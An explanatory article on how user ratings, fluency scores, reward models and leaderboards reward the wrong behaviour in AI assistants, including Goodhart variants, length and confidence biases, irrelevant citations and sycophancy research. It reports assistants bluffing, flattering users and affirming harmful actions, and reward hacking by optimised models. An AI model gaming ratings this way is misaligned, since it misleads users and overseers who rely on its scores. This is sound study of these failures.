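# How user-satisfaction, fluency and compliance metrics can reward the wrong behaviour in AI assistants

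## What do assistant metrics measure, and how can they be gamed?

An AI assistant is a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers people's requests in conversation. Developers compare and train assistants using metrics, which are rules that turn an assistant's answers, or people's reactions to them, into a number. Developers mostly want answers that are true and useful to the person who asked. That is the target, but it is hard to measure because someone has to check the facts or wait to see how things turned out. So developers use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies the target, such as a thumbs up or a score for good writing. Metric gaming means raising the proxy without raising the target, whether or not anyone intends it.

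Suppose someone asks, "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Is it safe if I reheat it?" One assistant says no, because bacteria that survive cooking can produce a toxin in warm rice, and reheating does not destroy the toxin. A second says the rice is perfectly safe if it is steaming hot all the way through, because heat kills bacteria. A third writes a well-written paragraph about how food safety depends on storage time, temperature and ingredients, and recommends following local guidance. The second reply is a bluff, because it expresses more confidence than the assistant's chance of being right warrants. The third is an evasive answer, because it gives only generalities when a useful answer was possible. Some common metrics would probably treat the three replies as follows.

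| Metric | Correct answer | Confident wrong answer | Polished non-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down on reading | Probably up, though the news is unwelcome | Probably up: it is clear, and it saves the rice | Uncertain |
| Score for fluent writing | High | High | High, perhaps the highest |
| Check for refusals | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Check against food-safety guidance | Pass | Fail | Fail |

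The entries are guesses about an invented case, but the pattern is general. Only the check against guidance picks out the correct answer. Somebody who already knows the answer has to do that check, and the person with the rice asked because they didn't know it.

### Satisfaction, fluency and compliance

The simplest way to measure user satisfaction is to ask users. Many assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some services send a short survey afterwards. But few people press the buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, found that users rated only about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, across about 2% of conversations. A thumbs-up rate based on so few ratings reflects a small minority of users, who may not resemble the rest.

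*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) notes that the same response can please one user and disappoint another, depending on what each expects and has asked for before. Its automatic evaluator therefore estimates satisfaction from both the conversation and a compact memory of the user. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests assistants on simulated users, moves further from thumbs-up ratings by fixing the criteria for meeting each need in advance. It gives every need it can score a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1, and averages the credits into a score out of 100. Praise from the user, such as "thanks!" after a wrong answer, does not count as evidence of satisfaction, and neither does the user's decision to stop.

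Side-by-side votes are the other common measure. The best-known site for them is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The designers chose comparisons because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading scale. People give thumbs, votes and most satisfaction survey ratings right after reading an answer, before they have used it.

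Fluency is how easy and natural a text is to read, whatever its content. It differs from coherence, which is whether the parts of an answer fit together and support its conclusion. For example, "Reheating cannot destroy the toxin, so heat the rice thoroughly and enjoy it" is fluent but contradicts itself. People or software can score fluency directly, but it also affects scores meant to measure overall quality.

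Compliance metrics measure whether the assistant did what the request or a rule required. A program can easily check some instructions, such as a 50-word limit or a reply in French, but others need judgement. Evaluators also count refusals, but the desired result depends on the request. A developer wants the assistant to refuse to help with a serious crime but to answer a question about rice. A crude refusal check looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that". A polished non-answer contains no such phrase, so the check counts it as compliant even though the user learned nothing from it.

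### From votes to a ranking

Arena has to turn a heap of votes, most of them between different pairs of models, into one list. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. If assistant A has strength a and assistant B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A pulls ahead.

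If assistant A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, its odds are 3 to 1, so the difference in their strengths, a − b, is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If C wins 60 of 100 against B, c − b is the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Setting b to zero gives the ranking A (1.10), C (0.41), B (0). The gap between A and C is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that A would win two in three votes against C, even though nobody has compared them. Real votes don't fit the formula exactly, so the software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, uses Bradley–Terry and an extension that supports a style-adjusted leaderboard.

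The formula uses only differences between strengths. Adding the same amount to every assistant's strength changes no prediction, so the ranking can't show whether the assistants are all good or all bad. The "both are bad" button gives some indication, but people's use of it shifts over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The share of "both are bad" votes also rose within individual voters, by 1.90 points a month, so changes in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise.

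In Chen and colleagues' model, a voter rejects both answers if neither reaches a threshold and otherwise picks the better one. The threshold can rise as better models become familiar, or voters can look more closely and find more flaws. Either change can lead voters to reject an answer they would have accepted a year earlier. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between last year's thumbs-up rate and this year's, and to prefer side-by-side votes. But side-by-side votes don't necessarily measure quality accurately. If voters reliably prefer the reassuring answer about rice, Bradley–Terry will produce a stable ranking with the reassuring assistant on top.

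### Reward models and model judges

Human votes are too slow and expensive to collect for every answer an assistant writes during training, so developers train a reward model to score answers instead. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the reward model until it tends to give the chosen answer the higher score. This training usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, now comparing two answers instead of two assistants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes two ways to use the scores. In reinforcement learning, developers change the assistant step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged assistant writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods steer the answers users get towards what raters liked, which can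 include flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

A model judge does a similar job without the special training. It is a language model that an evaluator prompts to grade or compare answers in place of a person. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the example of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that tests multi-turn conversation and instruction following, with models such as GPT-4 as judges. Evaluators use model judges because they can approximate human preferences at a scale that would be expensive to reach with people.

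Reward models and model judges approximate people's verdicts, which themselves only approximate quality. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match what they want, an error that Gao and colleagues' experiments do not capture. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge with no access to real outcomes can drift into rewarding fluency. It tracks this drift with a false-pass rate, a measure of how often a judge passes work that failed.

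*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy reward misspecified whenever it ranks outputs in a different order from the true objective. The proxy's scores can be inaccurate by any amount without affecting the choice between two answers, as long as the better one scores higher. A rating that puts the rice bluff above the correct answer gets the order wrong, which is the error that matters for training.

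### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general principle is Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four variants with different mechanisms.

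Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the target plus random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, when height is only imperfectly correlated with skill. Similarly, if new raters scored an assistant's ten highest-rated answers from last month, the average rating would probably fall, because some of those answers made the top ten only because their original rater was generous. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

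In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better, so it learns that length is good without limit. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. They report that, in practice, optimised models did write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

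Length can also illustrate causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but length itself contributes nothing, then padding an answer raises its score without improving it, even at moderate lengths. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct manipulation of the metric as causal Goodhart, as when a teacher alters grades. A product team could do the equivalent by hiding the thumbs-down button in a menu, which would raise the approval rate without changing any answers.

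In adversarial Goodhart, another party uses its knowledge of the metric to pursue its own goals. Leaderboards encourage this because a high rank is worth money to a developer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported undisclosed private testing on Arena, which let a developer try several versions of a model and publish only a favourable score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) restricts the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public, but this rule alone does not stop a developer from using private scores to choose which version to release. The other party could also be the assistant. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, but considered it entirely plausible that later models would.

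### Choosing the best of 100 answers

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Let each answer have a quality and a style, both random, independent, and drawn from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Style here means everything that pleases a rater without making the answer better. The rating is the sum:

rating = quality + style

An assistant writes 100 answers and the system keeps the one with the highest rating. How good is it?

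Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives the expected gap between the largest and smallest of 100 standard normal draws as 5.015. Cook also shows that the expected maximum is half of that, about 2.51, because the normal distribution is symmetric. The rating is a sum of two independent draws, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 ratings is therefore about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 on average.

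The 3.55 is part quality and part style. When quality and error are both normally distributed, quality's expected share of a high rating equals its share of the variance, a result that Gao and colleagues derive for reward models. Here the variances are equal, so quality and style each contribute about 1.77. Choosing by rating still beats choosing at random, which gives an average quality of 0, but the rating overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two. Choosing directly by quality would give an expected quality of 2.51, so choosing by rating loses about 30% of the possible gain.

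A developer who knows the variances can correct the estimate by halving every rating. *Embedded Agency* calls this variant the easiest to beat because the developer can "just use Bayes". Halving makes the estimate more accurate, but it leaves all 100 ratings in the same order, so the system still returns the same answer.

The loss grows when answers vary more in style. With a standard deviation of 3 for style and 1 for quality, the highest-rated of 100 answers has an expected rating of about 7.93, of which only a tenth, 0.79, is quality. A higher rating still always implies higher expected quality when style and quality are both normally distributed, but this can fail when the error has a different distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal,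 from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size increases.

So far style has varied by chance. Suppose instead that training can raise it without effort, for instance by teaching the assistant a more confident tone and tidier formatting, and that every answer gains 3 points of style. The best of 100 answers now has an expected rating of 6.55, but its expected quality is still 1.77. A single answer, with no selection, now has an average rating of 3, almost as high as the best of 100 had before, though its average quality is 0. Since a point of style raises the rating as much as a point of quality and is easier to produce, training that optimises for the rating will raise style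 rather than quality.

The result is worse if adding style slightly lowers quality, as when the assistant drops a caveat to sound more certain. If each added point of style lowers quality by half a point, four extra points raise the rating by a net 2 and lower quality by 2. The highest-rated of 100 answers then has an expected rating of 5.55 and an expected quality of −0.23, slightly below that of a random answer from the original assistant.

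None of this requires anyone to intend to deceive the rater. In the original example, the assistant does not change at all, and selection by score is enough. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise note that the regressional and extremal variants require only selection pressure. A developer could build ten versions of an assistant in good faith and release the one with the highest rating. If quality and style vary among versions as they did among answers, the winner's expected rating, based on Cook's figures, is about 2.18, with half of that due to style.

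## What do people reward when they rate an answer?

Most raters can't check an answer or don't take the time to, so they judge it by visible features: how long it is, how sure it sounds and whether it cites anything. These features often accompany good answers, but without checking, raters can't tell when a bad answer has them too.

### Judging by cues

Psychologists describe this situation with the lens model, which Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment in 1955. In this model, a judge who can't observe a quality directly infers it from cues, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the model to AI answers, where a reader might take an answer's length or layout as a sign that it is informative.

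Two correlations then determine how good the ratings are: the one between the cue and the quality, and the one between the cue and the rating. If a rater goes by length alone, apart from random noise, then

correlation(rating, quality) = correlation(length, quality) × correlation(length, rating)

Suppose the correlations on the right are 0.5 and 0.8. The ratings then have a correlation of 0.4 with quality, so they give some information about it but are far from a perfect measure. If training makes every answer long, the correlation between length and quality falls towards zero, and so does the correlation between ratings and quality, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

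A cue can affect a rating even when the rater infers nothing from it. A rater might think "this is long, so it must be thorough", but might also find the text easy to read and like it more without noticing why. In the second case, asking the rater for reasons won't reveal the cue. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 review by Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer on how processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a message, shapes impressions of quality independently of substance.

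In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly described a famous early demonstration, the Dr Fox lecture. They introduced an actor to professional educators as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour. He lectured charmingly on game theory in medical education, using invented words and contradictory statements, and the audience rated him favourably. But the experimenters didn't compare his lecture with a sound one or a dull one, so we can't tell how much his charm raised the ratings. Later experiments varied content and delivery separately. Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry reviewed them in 1982 and concluded that expressive delivery raised ratings much more than it raised students' test scores, while richer content raised test scores more than ratings.

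### Which features went with higher ratings

The most detailed evidence on AI answers comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants lived in 35 countries and held up to seven conversations each. At the start of a conversation, up to four models, out of 21 in total, answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings with a model of this form:

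rating = conversation + model + position + sum of (weight × feature) + error

The conversation term accounts for everything shared by answers to the same prompt, including the difficulty of the question and how generously that person rates. The model term accounts for how highly each model is rated overall, and the position term accounts for where the answer appears on the screen. The weights therefore measure whether, for example, longer answers tended to get higher ratings than shorter answers to the same prompt.

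Software measured twelve features of each answer. The weights below show how many rating points go with a one-standard-deviation difference in a feature between answers to the same prompt.

| Feature | What the software counted | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning between answer and prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | List items, headings and bold lines | +1.93 |
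| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, heavy repetition and invented dialogue | +1.58 |
| Caution | Phrases such as "seek medical advice" | +0.05 |
| Refusal language | Phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot provide" | −2.14 |

Coherence has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject, because the software checked for broken text but not for contradictions. A tidy answer that contradicted itself would have got full marks. Broken text was common because a length cap cut off 12.9% of the answers mid-sentence. The software also counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words as a rough measure of factual content, and that measure had a weight of −0.51.

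Length had the largest weight, but it doesn't explain most of what people liked. In the median conversation, 52 points separated the best-rated answer from the worst. The model and position terms alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%, leaving about three quarters unexplained. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. Length still mattered in these comparisons, but its weight was 1.84, compared with 5.56 for the opening answers. The weights from the opening answers predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of these pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

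After each conversation, participants also scored their top-rated opening answer on seven attributes. They tended to score longer answers as more factual and informative. The association was small, at 0.09 on a standardised scale where 1 would be a perfect match, or 0.16 when Chen and colleagues used the answer's own length instead of its length relative to the alternatives. By either measure, length was the feature most strongly associated with perceived factuality, while the density of numbers and names was barely associated with it. However, the survey combined "factual and informative" in a single item, so a participant could give a long answer a high mark because it contained more information, without thinking it any more accurate.

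### What people said they wanted

Before the conversations, the same participants had rated from 0 to 100 how important various attributes were to them, but they were not asked about length. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54.2.

If people reward what they say they want, those who rank an attribute higher should give it more weight when they rate answers. Chen and colleagues first tested this with their text measures, for example by checking whether people who prioritised helpfulness gave more weight to relevance. Averaged over seven attributes, the weight rose by 0.09 points per standard deviation of stated priority, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.25, so the result is consistent with no effect.

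The text measures could be at fault, since most of them matched participants' own perceptions poorly. So Chen and colleagues also built a profile of each model from how other participants had perceived its answers. With these profiles, stated priorities did predict ratings. People who cared more about an attribute gave relatively higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it, with an average effect of 0.85 when the analysis included all the measures together. In a separate check, the effect was 0.93 when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for the same attribute, but −0.06 when they deliberately paired it with the profile for a different one. They chose the comparison between measures after seeing some of the results, so it needs a fresh test. But it suggests that participants were sincere about their priorities. Participants rewarded the qualities they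 perceived, and length was one of the things correlated with those perceptions.

Participants' relative priorities did not detectably predict how much weight they gave to length, but their direct complaints about length did. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. A survey that asks only about factuality and helpfulness will not reveal this pattern. Asking raters to explain their choice will not reveal it either, because participants' reasons closely followed their perceptions of the chosen answer and had almost no association with its measured features.

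These are all associations. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so we can't tell from PRISM whether people liked long answers for their length or for what the extra words contained. The answers were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words. In a 2025 collection of votes on assistants with web search, average answer length ranged from 168 words for factual lookups to 423 for creative writing. The benefit of an extra hundred words may well be smaller for answers that long, or even negative.

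### Confident answers and missed errors

Experimenters can get closer to cause and effect by deliberately changing the tone of answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving hidden instructions to five language models. One instruction was to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers also marked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

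| Style of answer | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The order of the styles is reversed between the two columns. The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The rate of errors the crowdworkers found was about a tenth of the researchers' rate for assertive answers, but more than half of it for cautious ones.

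The percentages in the researchers' column are uncertain. The researchers marked 300 answers for each type of error, spread over five styles of instruction, so each percentage probably rests on 60 answers or fewer, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% comes to seven or eight answers. They also concede that their marks aren't strictly unbiased. Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors mainly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The figures also exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. The finding that crowdworkers missed most errors is more certain, since the gap is large even for answers with no special instruction.

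Separate groups rated the answers for overall quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness might make an answer seem better, or a good answer might seem more assertive.

There was evidence of such spillover in an earlier part of the study, where raters sometimes saw an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though an off-topic answer can be accurate and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the judgment of each part. It limits what a developer can gain by replacing one overall rating with separate ratings for accuracy, relevance and style, if the same hurried person gives all of them.

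Explanations can raise confidence in a similar way. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), showed participants answers from language models with explanations that varied in length and expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants did take expressions of doubt into account, and "I am not sure" lowered their confidence more than "I am somewhat sure" in all three experiments. Whether such phrases help people depends on the assistant's calibration, since an assistant that sounded unsure at random would lead them to trust the wrong answers.

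*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. It asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, before and after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The sample was small, and participants weren't asked to judge whether an answer was true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had people judge whether claims were true, with various kinds of help. Without help, people had little confidence in their verdicts, right or wrong, but with help, their average confidence in wrong verdicts was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Passages retrieved from a reference source raised confidence more than a model's explanation did, so a persuasive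 tone can't be the only cause.

These experiments don't test the choice that matters most for comparing assistants, between a confident wrong answer and a hedged right one. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the cautious and assertive answers differed in length and accuracy as well as tone. A cleaner design would use confident and hedged versions of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, keeping the facts and the length the same. Raters would choose between the right and the wrong answer in all four combinations. If the right answer won 70% of the time when both answers were confident, but only 45% when it alone was hedged, hedging would lower its win rate by 25 percentage points, and raters would pick the confident wrong answer more often than the right one.

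### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation should be a more useful cue than length or tone, because a reader can follow it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to citations by collecting 12,652 votes over seven weeks on a version of Chatbot Arena for assistants with web search. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how each feature shifted the odds of winning. Answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209).

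Miroyan and colleagues tested whether the quality of citations mattered in about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims and labelled the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. On the study's normalised scale, a one-unit advantage in either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to roughly 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

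Voters rewarded answers nearly as much for citations unrelated to the claim as for citations that supported it. When Miroyan and colleagues looked at the irrelevant citations, they found tangential sources, invented connections, and claims that differed slightly from what the page said. A reader would have to open the page to notice any of these problems. The study shows a correlation, so answers with many irrelevant citations might have had other qualities that voters liked. It also relies on a model's labels for the citations.

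*OmniScientist* (2025) reports that in votes on literature reviews, answers with more citations consistently scored higher, even when they discussed each reference only briefly. When the number of citations differed clearly, it was almost decisive.

Researchers who have the sources in front of them seem to judge differently. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions and found that the researchers preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes, separating the number of citations from their variety. An answer with one standard deviation more variety in its sources was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one with more citations in total was 3.5 points less likely. The effects went the same way in ResearchQA,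 a much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by people with or studying for doctorates. Those raters also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation.

The raters in both of Hou and colleagues' datasets had access to the cited sources, but Search Arena's voters could also click on the links, so we can't conclude that access makes people use citations properly. The researchers differed from those voters in expertise, in the questions they asked and probably in how much care they took. To show which of these matters, an experiment would have to randomly give some raters the relevant passage and others only the link.

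### Are longer answers simply better?

Much of this evidence could also mean that raters are judging correctly. A longer answer usually contains more information, and a list is often easier to use than a block of text. On this view, a metric that penalised length would penalise quality too.

For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers and scored a sample of 5,074 pairs on nine qualities. Coherence and completeness best predicted which answer people preferred, while factuality had a moderate influence, about the same as fluency and conciseness. If people want complete answers, longer ones will tend to win even when raters pay no attention to length. However, a language model scored coherence and completeness, and its scores may be biased by some of the same features that influence people. Also, about 70% of the sampled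 pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where readers vote on other people's comments.

If people prefer longer answers only because they treat length as a sign of quality, padding should raise ratings on every kind of question, even when it adds no information. If they prefer longer answers for the information, length should raise ratings more on questions where there is more to say, and a measure of new content should predict ratings in place of length when an analysis includes both.

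How much people reward length depends on the question. In Miroyan and colleagues' data, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for factual lookups, where a short answer will often do. In PRISM, length counted for more when the prompt was longer or the topic controversial, which is also where a fuller answer would be more useful. So people weren't rewarding length mechanically, though they still favoured longer answers to factual lookups.

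Comparisons between platforms support this. *SciArena* reports a length coefficient of 0.141 for its researchers, compared with 0.25 for the general public on Chatbot Arena. When Hou and colleagues accounted for how much of each answer's content was missing from its rival, length no longer had a significant effect on the researchers' votes. Unique content had a significant effect, adding 4.2 percentage points per standard deviation, as we would expect if researchers were rewarding information.

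In the ResearchQA votes, by contrast, length added 21.4 points and unique content had no significant effect. But all 169 comparisons were between the same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them generally wrote longer answers and was also better, its advantage would appear as an effect of length. The result is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues provide stronger evidence that people use length as a cue. Longer explanations didn't make participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as they should have if the extra length had given people useful information. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers began to repeat themselves. This fits both the idea that raters use length as a cue and the idea that they value the extra information, and a padded answer that avoids obvious repetition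 might do well in either case.

For confidence and citations, the charitable reading has less support. In Hosking and colleagues' data the assertive answers contained more errors, if anything, and irrelevant citations are no use to a reader. Still, voters were responding to more than appearances. Miroyan and colleagues entered the same Gemini model with and without web search in the ordinary Chatbot Arena, with its inline citations turned off. The two versions did about equally well overall across 544 contests, but voters preferred the version with search on factual lookups, which Miroyan and colleagues attribute to its more precise figures, dates and names. Precise details are more useful if they are right, but the voters probably didn't check them, and an assistant can also invent a precise date.

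## Do users prefer agreement to advice that serves them?

Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on who is asking, unlike its length, tone or citations. The same verdict on a quarrel will please one party and annoy the other. People who ask for advice often reveal which verdict they hope for, so an assistant can get good ratings from both parties by telling each that they are right. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when the facts or the users' interests don't support it.

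*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an influential early study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), tested five assistants and found that all of them tended to give way to the user. For example, they praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The researchers then looked for a cause in pairs of answers that people had already compared. They used a language model to label the features of each answer, and estimated how well each feature predicted which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. In another test, people chose between a correction of a common misconception and a well-written answer that endorsed it. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was difficult.

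That work mostly concerned claims that someone could look up. An answer about whether the user treated a friend fairly is harder to check, and an assistant can flatter the user in such an answer without stating anything false. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy. In their example, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", which disagrees with the user's words but approves of what the user did.

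### How often assistants side with the user

The first of two parts of Cheng and colleagues' study, published in *Science* in March 2026, measures how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do. The models included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and seven models with openly available weights. The researchers used a model, whose judgements they had checked against those of human raters, to classify each answer as explicitly affirming the user's action, explicitly declining to affirm it, or doing neither. The endorsement rate is the share of answers that affirmed the action, excluding those that did neither.

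| Type of request | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
| Reddit posts whose author readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | No figure | 47% |

The Reddit posts came from a forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

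The main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, since a ratio can't be calculated where the human rate is zero. For the general requests, the table gives a figure of 48%. If that is also in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions, compared with 39% for people. If it were a ratio, the models' rate would be only about 58%.

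The rates also leave out answers that took no clear side. The median model took a side on only 885 (29%) of the general requests and 1,432 (22%) of the harmful statements.

The 51% endorsement rate for Reddit posts doesn't by itself show a bias towards the user. Cheng and colleagues selected posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so a model could err only by being too kind. A model answering at random would have endorsed about half of them. The general requests are better evidence of a bias because people endorsed some of those actions and rejected others, and the models endorsed far more than people did.

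It is also unclear which people the models should be compared with. Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, raised methodological questions about the study in a letter to *Science* in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single group is the right comparison, because users treat an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They had used the judgments of strangers with no stake in the conflict, and they report that crowdworkers' judgments gave similar results. They leave open whether people closer to the user would have differed more or less from the models. If friends endorse more than strangers do, the models would look less unusual. The choice of comparison group affects only the first part of the study. The second part compares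 users who received affirming answers with users who received disapproving ones, so it doesn't need a human standard for normal agreement.

### What agreement did to people and to their ratings

The second part consists of three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Cheng and colleagues preregistered them, recording their planned analyses in advance. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the author. Participants read either an affirming reply or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

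In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns. One version of the model affirmed what they had done and the other disapproved. Cheng and colleagues checked that the affirming version endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do.

Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points higher or lower their answers were after an affirming reply than after a disapproving one.

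| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
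| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant. In relative terms, participants felt 25% to 62% more in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. They rated the affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. Among participants who knew they were dealing with an AI, trust rose by 6% to 9% and intention to return by 13%.

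The effects on judgment were about half as large in the real conversations as in the first set of imagined dilemmas, perhaps because people already have a view of their own quarrels and an eight-turn chat does not shift it far. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. Cheng and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, but it is useful because it looks at what people wrote instead of what they said they would do. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect.

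The second and third rows of the table show that people gave higher ratings to the reply that left them less willing to repair a relationship. A product team that looked only at quality scores would choose the affirming model in all three experiments.

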